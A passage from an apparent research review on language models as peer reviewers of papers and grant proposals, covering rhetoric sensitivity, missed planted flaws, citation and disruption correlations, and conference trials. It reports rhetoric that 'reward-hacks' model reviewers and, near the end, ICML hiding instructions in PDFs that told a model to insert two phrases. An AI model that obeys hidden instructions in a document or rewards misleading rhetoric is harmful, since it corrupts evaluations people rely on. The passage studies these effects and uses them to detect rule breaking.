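| Sophisticated vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The models' scores depended on how strongly a paper stated its case and hardly at all on whether its prose was simple or elaborate. Emphasising the results instead of playing them down raised the share of papers that received at least a 6, roughly an acceptable score, by 13 percentage points. Doing the same for novelty raised it by 12 points, and for breadth by 9. These three aspects had the largest effects both on papers that human reviewers had rated low and on those they had rated high.

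Changing the emphasis on results comes closest to testing concreteness bias on research papers. Both versions were supposed to report the same figures, but one drew more attention to the comparisons that favoured the paper. This tests the effect of displaying numbers more prominently, but not the effect of having fewer of them.

These models gave higher scores to papers that claimed more novelty, which one would not expect from a reviewer biased against new ideas. But cautious claims lowered scores more than bold claims raised them. Researchers doing speculative work often have good reason to be cautious, since they don't yet know whether the idea will succeed. A model could mark down their papers for the hedging alone, even if it had no bias against speculative research.

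Telling the models to be strict left them about as sensitive to wording as before. The strict instructions required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the models not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but for emphasis on results, the score difference between the two versions grew from 0.46 to 0.72 points. A funder who wants a model to ignore presentation will probably need more than an instruction to ignore it.

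The reviewing models also differed in how they responded to the rewriting. GPT-5.5's scores changed relatively little, while those of GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash changed a lot. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the rewritten papers about 0.2 points below the originals on average, though it too gave higher scores to the more assertive versions than to the cautious ones.

Some of this sensitivity may be legitimate. The rewriting models could reorganise the text and change captions and tables, so the stronger versions may have made real evidence easier to find. Human reviewers might have responded in the same way, but none scored the new versions. But the changes affected the models' ratings of soundness and contribution more than their ratings of presentation, which suggests that the models treated confident writing as a sign of better science. Baumann and colleagues also found that rewriting alone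 could raise a paper's model score. Authors can also deliberately write texts that mislead model reviewers.

### Machine-styled papers and negative topics

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference in which models wrote and reviewed papers. They collected 100 human submissions to ICLR and had two DeepSeek models write other papers from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 also played the reviewers. It gave the machine-written papers an average score of 6.21 and the human ones 5.94. With a passing mark of 6, it would have accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human ones.

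To save time, Li and colleagues had the model predict the results in the machine-written papers instead of running the experiments. A reviewer who sees only the text is unlikely to discover this. But in the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the machine-written paper, human judges still preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the machine-written one 33% of the time.

Those pairs compare different research, so they don't isolate the effect of style. A second experiment isolated it by having a model rephrase human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content. After the model had rephrased 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, a gain nearly as large as the gap between machine-written and human papers. No people scored the rephrased versions, so part of the gain may reflect a real improvement in readability. Length can't explain the preference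 for machine-written papers, since they were shorter than the human ones.

Li and colleagues also report that revision raised the scores of rejected human-written papers by 0.36 points. These papers all had low scores to begin with, so chance alone would have raised some of them. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* shows how much a change in score can depend on the starting score. Emphasizing results more strongly raised scores by 1.05 points for papers that a model had first scored between 1 and 3, but lowered them by 0.19 for papers it had first scored at 8 or higher.

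Some human-written papers failed the simulated review even after five revisions. The researchers noticed that low-scoring papers often dealt with bias, risks, attacks on AI systems or limitations. Human-written papers tended to score lower the more words about these topics their abstracts contained, but scores rose with the number of such words among machine-written papers, which kept a positive tone throughout. The researchers conclude that model reviewers undervalue critical work, especially when it sounds negative.

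That would matter a lot for speculative projects, whose authors ought to discuss risks and limitations openly. But the evidence is a correlation between keywords and scores. Papers about limitations may differ from others in many ways, such as proposing fewer new methods, and nobody rewrote the same paper in a positive and a negative tone. ICLR's own reviewers were also unenthusiastic about the papers that kept failing, giving them about 5 out of 10, although the conference accepted one. The rewriting experiment, in which cautious wording received lower scores, is better evidence of a related problem.

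### Damaged grant proposals

A model can be too sensitive to wording and still miss changes that matter. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) tested this on six real computer science applications to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI. They designed 42 changes that should each make an application worse. They inflated budgets, compressed timetables, removed key staff and deleted explanations. Some of these edits changed the project itself, so a good reviewer should have objected.

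The reviewer was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Overall, it detected only 21% of the damage. It detected more when it reviewed related sections separately than when it read the whole proposal at once. The table gives the share detected each way, counting a partial mention as half.

| Damaged element | Whole proposal at once | Related sections separately |
|---|---|---|
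| Fit with the funding call | 36% | 53% |
| Budget | 27% | 39% |
| Timetable | 21% | 27% |
| Competence of the team | 9% | 13% |
| Expected impact | 5% | 32% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% |

The model did best on fit with the call, but the researchers tested this by editing the funder's call and leaving the proposal unchanged. They suspect that the model knew the usual form of such documents from its training and noticed where the edited call departed from it.

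The model rarely flagged damage to clarity, and never commented on unexplained acronyms or missing connecting phrases. Thorne and colleagues think that models work out the intended meaning and so miss that the text has become harder to read. Human reviewers often complain about unclear writing. This suggests that clarity would help a proposal less with the model than with a human reviewer, contrary to the idea that models reward clear presentation. However, the test measured only the model's comments, and its scores may have changed even when it didn't mention clarity.

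The detection rates for changes to impact matter more for long-term research. The model missed almost every change to the expected benefits when it read the whole proposal at once, but caught about a third when it read section by section. A funder's choice of procedure could therefore affect how much a project's promised benefits count.

The researchers also tried a panel of five simulated reviewers with different leanings, including an enthusiast for breakthroughs and a sceptic about methods. The panel detected no more damage than a single reading, and its scores were no more consistent. Only 11% of the variation in its scores reflected differences between the proposals, compared with 14% for a single reading and 50% for the separate sections. The study did not test whether the enthusiast helped ambitious projects, but scores this noisy would be a poor way to find them.

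In a separate comparison with real reviews of two of the proposals, the model raised many specific points about data protection and environmental sustainability. Human reviewers usually just noted that the applicants had handled ethics adequately. This and the better results for budgets and timetables suggest that the model does best on items it can check against a rule or another part of the application.

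The 21% detection rate can't be compared with that of human reviewers, because none looked for the same damage. People also missed most of the planted weaknesses in the experiment that Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe. The results come from one small model and six proposals from a single university department, and larger models might do much better.

### Preference for machine-written text, or leniency towards weak papers?

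In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) show how easily a difference in quality can look like self-preference. They analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a language model, and counted a text as model-assisted if that share was above 15%.

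The ICLR data do not clearly show that model-assisted reviewers favour model-assisted papers. These reviewers scored unassisted papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. That apparent bonus of 0.38 points shrank to 0.10, which could have been due to chance, when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, using the 10,945 papers that had received both assisted and unassisted reviews. Among accepted papers, they found no clear bonus.

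Their explanation is that model-assisted papers were more common among weak submissions, making up 6.2% of the lowest-rated and 2.2% of the highest-rated, and that model-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers, whoever had written them. Model-assisted reviews would therefore appear to favour model-assisted papers on average, even if no reviewer cared whether the text was machine-written.

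The effect was larger when GPT-4o wrote the whole review. Its scores exceeded the human ones by 2.25 points for model-assisted papers and by 1.62 for the others, but this difference between the groups also disappeared among accepted papers. GPT-4o had given almost every paper between 6 and 7. A reviewer that gave every paper a 6.5 would have no preference, but the same comparison would make it appear to strongly favor model-assisted papers. Human reviewers at ICLR gave those papers an average of 4.15 and the others 5.12, so a constant 6.5 would be 2.35 points above the human average for the first group and 1.38 above it for the second. The apparent bonus would be 0.97 points, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o.

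The same explanation does not work for the physics proposals that Liu and colleagues tested at Kavli IPMU, a research institute of the University of Tokyo. The physicists there rated the human and machine-written plans equally on average, so a reviewer with flat scores would have shown no gap. The models also rated the machine-written plan higher in all eight projects, while the physicists rated the human plan higher in five. Without a bias either way, the models would have produced that result only about once in 256 tries. Spelling mistakes can't explain the gap either, because the researchers had ChatGPT correct the human plans before anyone scored them.

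The two studies also used different kinds of text. A paper with 15% machine-written text is mostly human writing, while the machine-written physics plans were written entirely by a model. GPT-4o is also much older than the two main models that judged the physics plans. Some recent models probably prefer fully machine-written plans, though the evidence covers only eight projects. For ordinary papers written with some help from a model, there is little sign of such a preference once quality is taken into account.

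### Numbers and distant benefits

None of these research teams reports the effect of changing only the amount of quantification, or only the date at which the benefits arrive. Thorne and colleagues came closest with an edit that replaced exact figures with words, so that a survey of 1,250 participants became a survey of many participants. But they give detection rates only for broad types of damage, so the effect of this edit is unknown. Removing real figures also removes evidence, which makes the edit a poor test of concreteness bias.

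Another edit made the expected impact sound short-term or long-term. In the published example, the original text describes a significant boost in translation efficiency, the short-term version describes a minor refinement, and the long-term version describes a fundamental shift. These versions differ in the size of the benefit and give no dates, so even separate results for each would not show whether a model undervalues distant benefits.

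## Tests against citations, disruption and other later outcomes

When a model reviewer and a human panel disagree about an unusual paper, later events can help settle which was right. Within a few years, other researchers have adopted the paper's method or ignored it, and their citations roughly record which they did. Citations are also human opinions, but they come from many people outside the panel, who knew more than its members did.

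### Disruption and unusual combinations

A citation count measures how much attention a paper received, but not whether it changed the direction of research. The disruption index tries to capture this by looking at what else the citing papers cite. Suppose that a later papers cite only the paper in question (the focal paper), b cite both it and its references, and c cite only its references. The index is

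D = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

D runs from −1 to 1. With a = 60, b = 30 and c = 10, D is 30/100 = 0.3, so later researchers mostly treat the paper as a new starting point. If 910 papers instead of 10 had cited only the references (c = 910), D would be 30/1,000 = 0.03. A high D is therefore unlikely for a paper that builds on a very famous predecessor, regardless of the paper's own contribution.

The disruption index, D, agrees fairly well with expert opinion. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) used an earlier survey in which 20 researchers from nine disciplines had named papers that disrupted their field and papers that developed existing ideas. The disruptive papers had an average D of 0.21, and the others averaged −0.011. If you picked one paper of each kind at random, the disruptive one would have the higher D 83% of the time. The researchers named papers they remembered,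 so the survey provides little evidence of how well the index works for obscure ones.

Atypicality measures something else, namely how unusual a paper's combination of sources is. For every pair of journals in the reference list, researchers calculate

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation,

where "observed" is how often papers cite the two journals together. The expected number and the standard deviation come from shuffling citations at random. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, uses ten such shuffles and keeps each journal's total number of citations fixed. If chance would produce 50 joint citations with a standard deviation of 10, a pair with only 20 has a z of −3 and a pair with 80 has a z of +3. Low values therefore mark unusual pairs. The 10th percentile of a paper's z-scores describes its most unusual combinations, and the median describes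 how conventional its sources are overall. Because a low 10th percentile means high novelty, Li and colleagues reverse its sign.

Across 41 million journal articles, Li and colleagues found that papers with more atypical sources tended to be less disruptive. For example, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers cites seven standard works of logic and mathematics. Its atypicality score is very conventional, but its disruption score (D) is 0.71. The researchers argue that a new idea replaces an old one by doing the same job better, so it usually stays within the same topic, whereas an idea that joins distant topics extends them without replacing anything.

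They also compared 2,461 pairs of versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the later journal article. When a work's sources became more atypical between versions, its disruption fell. Longer reference lists may explain part of this, since each added reference gives later papers another chance to cite both the paper and one of its references.

Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty in their grant competition by counting new pairs of subject terms, which is close to measuring atypicality. The penalty they found for novel proposals may not apply to disruptive projects, which can look ordinary when proposed. A model reviewer could likewise penalize one kind of originality but not the other.

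### Nine models and the later record

*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of model scores with disruption. The researchers collected 28,033 papers with their human review scores, mostly submissions to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2017 and 2023. Nine open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 read the full texts and scored them from 1 to 10. The researchers then matched the papers by title to a database of 134 million publications, described in *SciSciNet* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2023), and calculated how the scores correlated with measures from that database.

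| Measure | Models | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Citations within five years | 0.21 (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.14 |
| Disruption index | −0.21 (GPT-OSS-120B) | −0.09 |
| "Novelty" (10th percentile of z) | about 0.04 to 0.10 | −0.10 |
| "Conventionality" (median of z) | about 0.05 to 0.15 | −0.13 |

Scores from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model from 2025, correlated slightly more strongly with later citations than the human reviewers' scores did. Both the model and the humans tended to score disruptive papers lower, but the model's tendency was stronger. Its correlation of −0.21 between score and disruption means that, of two papers, the more disruptive one gets the higher score roughly 43% of the time, compared with about 47% for the human reviewers. GPT-OSS-120B had the most negative correlation of the nine models, so the typical model was closer to the human reviewers than GPT-OSS-120B was.

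The two lower rows seem to show that the models preferred papers that were both more novel and more conventional, probably because a high "novelty" score here means conventional sources. Lin and colleagues store both measures as raw z-scores, so a high value on either one means conventional sources. Akella and colleagues use the database's measures and do not mention reversing either one. If they left the values as they were, the models slightly preferred papers with conventional sources on both measures, and the human reviewers slightly preferred papers with unusual ones.

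If they did reverse the sign, both correlations could still be positive, because a paper can have mostly conventional sources and a few very unusual pairs. Lin and colleagues note that this mixture is typical of the highest-impact papers. But the human reviewers would then have disliked both unusual and conventional sources, which is harder to explain.

Neither reading deserves much weight, because the z-scores cover only journals and machine-learning papers mostly cite conference papers and preprints. For this reason, Li and colleagues left out the atypicality score of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

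Akella and colleagues do not state how many papers the disruption correlations rest on. When they later tested a new prompt on the same subset, they had 339 papers for GPT-OSS-120B and 976 for Qwen3-Next. The difference between −0.21 and −0.09 could well be chance with 339 papers, but probably not with 976. The citation figures are puzzling because the 2023 edition of the database has five-year counts only for papers published up to 2016, and nearly two-thirds of the collection comes from conferences held in 2021 or later. Those papers were less than five years old when the study appeared in December 2025.

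The choice of papers may matter even more. Akella and colleagues describe a subset used to test whether reviewers could spot "hits", which are papers among the most cited in their field. It contains hits that human reviewers had rated highly, hits they had missed, and other papers they had rated highly, but not the papers they had correctly rated low. Suppose reviewers rate 40 of 50 hits highly and 40 of 50 other papers low. The correlation between a high rating and being a hit is 0.6. Without the 40 papers correctly rated low, it is −0.2.

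Such a selection would weaken the human reviewers' results much more than the models', because the models' scores had little relation to the human ones. GPT-OSS-120B's small advantage in predicting citations may therefore be an artefact. The selection could either raise or lower the correlation with disruption.

In the new prompt, Akella and colleagues told the models that most papers deserve a score between 4 and 7 and that only 5% deserve an 8 or more. They also raised the models' reasoning effort, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated. Scores became less inflated, and their average distance from the human score fell from 1.88 to 1.13 points for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2.78 to 1.85 for Qwen3-Next. However, the models agreed no better with the human reviewers about which papers were good. The researchers do not report whether the new scores were still lower for disruptive papers.

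### Equal citations, different papers

In a later study, human scores tracked citations better than a language model's did, the reverse of the earlier result. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) used the citation counts of 126 ICLR 2025 submissions as of August 2026. The human scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with citations, compared with 0.38 for the best of several methods using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model was given only abstracts or short summaries, whereas the reviewers had the full papers.

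Both correlations are higher than they would be at a real conference, because the researchers drew their sample from the whole range of scores, including the rare extremes. The human reviewers also had an advantage over the model, because their scores partly influenced the citations they were used to predict. A high score helps a paper get accepted, and acceptance brings it readers who may cite it. One of the model's methods, which scored five papers together, still predicted citations after Huang and Zhou controlled for the human scores, so its scores seem to contain information that the human scores lacked.

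Selections with similar citation counts can also favor different kinds of papers. *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to compare pairs of the 7,158 submissions to ICLR 2024, combined the results into a ranking, and accepted as many papers from the top as the conference had. The model's selection averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 19.4 for the conference's selection and 8.6 for papers chosen at random. When GPT-4o mini scored papers one at a time, most scores were 6 or 7, and its selection averaged 11.4 citations.

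The two selections had nearly equal average citations but contained quite different papers. The model accepted 41% of the papers that the conference had accepted, compared with the 31% expected from random choice. The model's top papers were also less novel. Zhang and colleagues measured novelty by how far a paper's abstract was from the most similar abstract at the same conference. This measure does not depend on either set of reviewers' judgments, so the result is one of the few that directly support the idea that model reviewers choose safer work than humans do.

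The lower novelty may partly reflect the model's preferences between fields. GPT-4o mini accepted 56% of the robotics papers and 12% of those on learning theory, while the conference accepted 32% and 50%. A preference for crowded fields would lower the average novelty even if the model treated novel papers fairly within each field. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that kept the conference's mix of fields, in which the accepted papers averaged 19.0 citations, but they measured novelty on the version without that control.

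They suggest that the model was trained on a lot of applied work, or that the model could not follow the mathematics. Either explanation may not apply to newer models, and GPT-5-mini rated theory papers especially generously in the study by Zhu and colleagues.

### Ideas that later papers took up

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, came closer to the situation of a grant reviewer by testing ideas instead of finished papers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, wrote 200 ideas on ten topics in artificial intelligence. For half of them it could search the literature from before June 2023. A program then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. If an idea closely matched one or more of these papers, it received the highest score among them, calculated as

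0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if a leading conference had published the paper.

An idea without a match received 0. Separately, the model Qwen3-32B rated every idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, feasibility and expected impact, and gave an overall rating.

Among the 100 ideas written with a literature search, those that the judge rated higher for novelty or expected impact tended to have lower scores (rank correlations of −0.29 and −0.22), while those it rated more feasible tended to have higher scores (0.25). None of these correlations was clear among the 100 ideas written without a search. The judge rated that second group higher for novelty and impact on average, but only 42% of its ideas matched a later paper, compared with 81% of the ideas written with a search.

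Qwen3-32B gave an 8 to a broad proposal for a game-theoretic framework to align systems of many AI agents, which matched no later paper. It gave 7.33 to a plan for making image generators more efficient, which it judged incremental but which resembled a later paper with 53 citations. A preference for incremental work should have produced the opposite ranking. The model seems instead to overrate ambitious framing, which fits the preference for vague answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in other models. Such a judge might give high scores to speculative proposals, but mainly to those written in sweeping language, so a careful account of one risky experiment would gain little.

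The test favours conformity, as Jiang acknowledges. An idea that nobody else pursued within 30 months scores 0, whether it was worthless or far ahead of its time. The negative correlation with novelty is therefore partly what a good judge would produce, since a novel idea should resemble few other papers. The score also depends heavily on where the matching paper appeared. The median for ideas written with a search was 0.403, barely more than the 0.4 for a leading conference, so citations probably made little difference for many of them.

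The negative correlation could also arise without the judge favouring grand claims. Qwen3-32B came out in 2025, so its training data may have included many of the "future" papers from after June 2023. If it matched an idea to one of those papers, it would reasonably rate the idea as less novel.

### Asking models about disruption

In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini directly how disruptive a paper would be, using the titles and abstracts of all 36,113 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. A paper from the 2% that other ICLR papers cited most received a higher rating than a randomly chosen other paper only 42% of the time, worse than guessing. But Huang told the model to distinguish disruption from citation counts, so it may have been right to give some highly cited papers low ratings.

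Human scores did not predict disruption either. The ordinary disruption index worked badly because Huang counted only citations between ICLR papers, which left so few links that most values fell near 0 or 1. Huang therefore relied on a newer measure, which represents the research a paper draws on and the research that follows it as two lists of numbers and calculates how much they differ. Among 8,586 accepted papers, this measure had a correlation of −0.003 with the average human score. Rejected papers were, on average, as disruptive as accepted ones. Akella and colleagues found that human reviewers leaned slightly against disruptive papers, but that result may depend on the index or on their choice of papers.

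Far stronger models have also had trouble judging how disruptive papers are. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 300 papers from 1996 to 2023 in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. The models rated seven qualities of each paper from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings with values calculated from citation databases. The correlations were close to zero for disruptiveness, semantic novelty and conceptual innovation, even when the models could look up a paper's references and some of the papers that cited it.

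A correlation near zero means that the models could not recognise disruptive papers, not that they marked them down. Gao and colleagues do not report whether the models' overall scores fell as disruption rose, and no human experts rated the papers for comparison. Some of the targets are also strange. "Conceptual innovation", for instance, depends on the number and range of concepts and topics a database assigns to a paper, so a sensible judge of new ideas might well disagree with it.

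The benchmark's overall score itself leans conservative. Citations make up 29.5% of it and the journal's prestige 15.3%, while disruptiveness makes up only 8.9%. The researchers set these weights by how well each quality predicted citations and journal prestige among 998 papers in quantum physics. A model that gave a high overall score to an obscure but disruptive paper would therefore score worse on the benchmark.

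Without tools, the models tended to rate papers too highly. Database tools improved the results of most models. With them, Qwen 3.8 Max reached a correlation of 0.78 with the overall score in physics, but only 0.31 in medicine. One of the tools returned the paper's citation count, which was the largest part of that score. A reviewer of a new paper can't look up its future citations, so the results with tools are little evidence that the models can predict a paper's impact.

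### Fashion, memory and missing papers

Papers on fashionable subjects tend to get more citations because more researchers work in those fields and can cite them. Huang found that human reviewers already favor such subjects. They scored papers on text-to-video generation and vision transformers higher than the papers' later disruption would justify, and scored papers on quantum machine learning and active learning lower. Training a model reviewer to predict citations would probably strengthen this tendency.

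Citations to long-horizon work can also arrive too late to be counted. Li and colleagues compared the most disruptive 5% of papers with the most novel 5%, and found that the disruptive ones were more likely to go unnoticed for years before their citations rose. A model that perfectly predicted citations over five years, let alone over the 30-month window in Jiang's study, could still undervalue such papers.

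Models may also have seen the outcomes during training. The papers that Akella and colleagues used were at least two years old, and a model that recognises a famous paper could give it a high score without judging its quality. This would raise the correlation with citations, but its effect on the correlation with disruption is hard to predict. Hiding the title would help little if the model also recognises the text. SciTaste-Bench may have the same problem, because all its papers are older than the models.

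In Jiang's study, the idea-writing model's training data ran until December 2023, six months past the June cutoff. Jiang calls this gap a safety margin, but it means the training data could have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. Huang and Zhou largely avoid this problem because OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, months before researchers submitted their papers to ICLR 2025, so its training data could not have included those papers' later citation counts.

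That solution works for early citations but not for benefits that take years to appear. Researchers could have today's models score new papers and then wait ten years, but by then nobody would be using those models. They could instead train a model only on older text and test it on later papers whose outcomes are already known, though that model would probably be weaker than the ones people use.

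Rejected work is the hardest to follow. Huang could not find 71.2% of the 24,900 rejected ICLR submissions on a preprint server or in any indexed publication. Those that reappeared were about as disruptive as the accepted papers, but their authors had reason to persist, so they may have been the better rejected papers. Citation counts cannot show that reviewers wrongly rejected a paper if its authors then gave up on it.

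The gap is wider for grants because unfunded projects often never start. Machado's grant study, for example, compares GPT-4o's choices with human choices, not with what the projects achieved. A funder could partly fill this gap by funding a few randomly chosen applications that its reviewers had rejected, recording the model's scores before the work began, and following the projects for as long as their benefits might take to appear.

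## Trials and everyday use at conferences and journals

A conference that reviews thousands of papers at once can quickly test what a model changes by providing it for a random subset of papers or reviewers and comparing the scores and decisions with the rest. ICLR did this in 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. Between those trials, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence added a model review to every paper.

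### Feedback for reviewers at ICLR 2025

At ICLR 2025, a language model commented on reviews, while people reviewed the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that read a review together with the paper and pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed it to improve the reviewer's points without adding new ones, and it did not see the reviewer's scores.

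Each review went through five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Two calls drafted feedback independently, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty comments, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Automatic tests then checked that the feedback was constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than repeat the review and had the right format. If the feedback failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

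The researchers randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback, and most of the others did not need any. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group.

Reviewers who revised after feedback added about 80 words on average. But they had chosen to revise, and reviewers who submitted early were more likely to do so. The randomized comparison found a much smaller effect, with reviews selected for feedback growing by 14 words more than control reviews, or about 17 words for each review that received feedback. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs. These pairs came from reviews where the reviewer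 had adopted most of the feedback, so they show the system at its best.

Discussion also became slightly longer, with authors' replies growing by 6% and reviewers' answers to them by 5.5%. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a gain of about 3 percentage points.

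Thakkar and colleagues compared acceptance for all papers together, so their result doesn't show whether the feedback helped or hurt unconventional ones. It could have hurt them, since nearly half of it asked reviewers to make their concerns about methods more specific, and the next largest group asked for particular analyses, baselines or references, which are easier to supply for incremental work. It could also have helped, because a reviewer who has to justify the bare complaint "not novel" may find that no earlier paper supports it.

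### A model review for every AAAI-26 paper

AAAI went further for its 2026 conference and had a model review the papers themselves. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that the system reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main track's full review phase in less than a day, at a cost of less than $1 per paper. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing credits.

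The system used GPT-5 and examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check experiments and mathematics, and search the web to compare the paper with earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. A second model screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to an author's identity, and the organisers inspected those it flagged.

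Each model review was clearly labeled and contained no score or recommendation. It appeared beside at least two human reviews and replaced none of them. Senior committee members could use both kinds when deciding which papers advanced to a second phase. Papers that advanced received further human reviews, and their authors could reply to both the model's review and the human ones.

The organisers collected 5,834 survey responses, each about a single review. Respondents rated the model reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the gap was largest for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and for raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). But respondents found the model reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues, make technical errors and offer unhelpful suggestions. 53.9% of respondents considered the model reviews useful and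 20.2% did not.

The overall gaps are hard to interpret because people chose whether to respond and because the mix of raters differed between the two kinds of review. Committee members wrote 71% of the responses about model reviews, while authors wrote 65% of those about human reviews. If committee members gave every review 0.5 and authors gave every review 0, the model reviews would come out 0.18 points ahead even though neither group saw any difference. The mix of raters cannot explain the whole result, however, because Biswas and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately and found that each tended to prefer the model reviews, though the preference was weaker among committee members.

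Among 320 usable written comments, the most frequent complaint about the pilot was that the model reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. One author, who otherwise praised the review, thought models could miss "the novelty of work that deviates slightly from mainstream approaches".

A separate test gave a similar result. The researchers had a model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference, and a model judged whether the reviews caught them. The full system caught 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance, a category that included how a paper relates to earlier work. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53% on its own, so the system dropped some of that stage's findings when it compiled the final review.

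The pilot cannot show how much the model reviews affected decisions, because every paper received one, which left no comparison group. Of the committee members who responded, 13.8% said the model review had changed their view of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Biswas and colleagues do not report whether those changes helped or hurt unconventional papers.

### Two policies at ICML 2026

In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using language models. For 2026 it ran two policies side by side. The conservative policy prohibited models at every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or draft the review.

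Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran two randomized comparisons within the limits that authors and reviewers had set. They moved a random tenth of the 16,877 main-track papers whose authors had agreed to the permissive policy to the conservative one. They also randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who had agreed to either one, and compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers.

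The table shows the results for papers.

| Outcome | 1,686 papers moved to the conservative policy | 15,191 papers left under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Quality rated by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

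The policies made almost no difference to decisions, scores or confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, rated these reviews slightly better, but adjusting for length removed about half of that advantage. In the comparison of reviewers, permissive reviews were again somewhat longer, but scores for the same paper differed by only 0.002 points and quality ratings did not clearly differ.

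The two groups differed less in practice than in the written policies. A paper under the permissive policy could still have reviewers who worked under the conservative one, and many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 valid responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy said they had used a model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one prohibited use. These uses included brainstorming criticisms or questions (24.2%), drafting an outline or part of the review (16.2%) and identifying strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). Reviewers often blamed their workload or said they had not known what the limits were.

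The true rates could be higher, because the organisers did not survey reviewers they had already caught. They had looked for violations by hiding instructions in the PDFs that told a model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that this method detected 506 reviewers under the conservative policy, and that the conference rejected 497 papers as a result. The phrases appeared in only about 1.5% of the reviews under that policy, because the method works only if a reviewer uploads the file and keeps both phrases.

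Pangram, a commercial detector, suggested far more use. Among the randomized reviewers, it classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the conservative policy and 35% under the permissive policy. Detectors often mistake polished human reviews for machine-written ones, so Pangram probably overcounted the reviews written by a model. Still, the gap between the two groups shows that the policy changed what some reviewers did.

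The size of the effect that the null result rules out depends on how much the policy changed model use. The comparison of reviewers is compatible with a difference in average score of up to about 0.07 points in either direction on the six-point scale. If the policy changed model use in 13% of reviews, as the detector results suggest, the effect on those reviews could be as large as 0.55 points. The survey results suggest that it changed use for 69% of reviewers, since 91.5% used a model under the permissive policy and 22.5% under the conservative one. The limit would then be about 0.1 points. The trial mainly tested help with reading and writing, so its results do not carry over to reviews that a model writes alone.

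### Unconventional papers in an average

Kim and colleagues do not report separate results for unconventional papers, and the overall averages could easily hide an effect on them. Suppose a tenth of the papers are unconventional and model assistance lowers their chance of acceptance from 27% to 17%. If the conference accepts a fixed number of papers, the other papers' chance rises by about 1.1 percentage points and the overall acceptance rate stays the same.

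The effect would be hard to see even if no other papers gained, because the overall rate would fall by 1 point and the comparison at ICML has a margin of error of about 2.2 points. Similarly, if unconventional papers lost 0.3 points each, the average score for all papers would fall by 0.03, which is within the margin of error of about 0.04. Kim and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of scores, but that distribution would stay the same if unconventional and conventional papers swapped scores.

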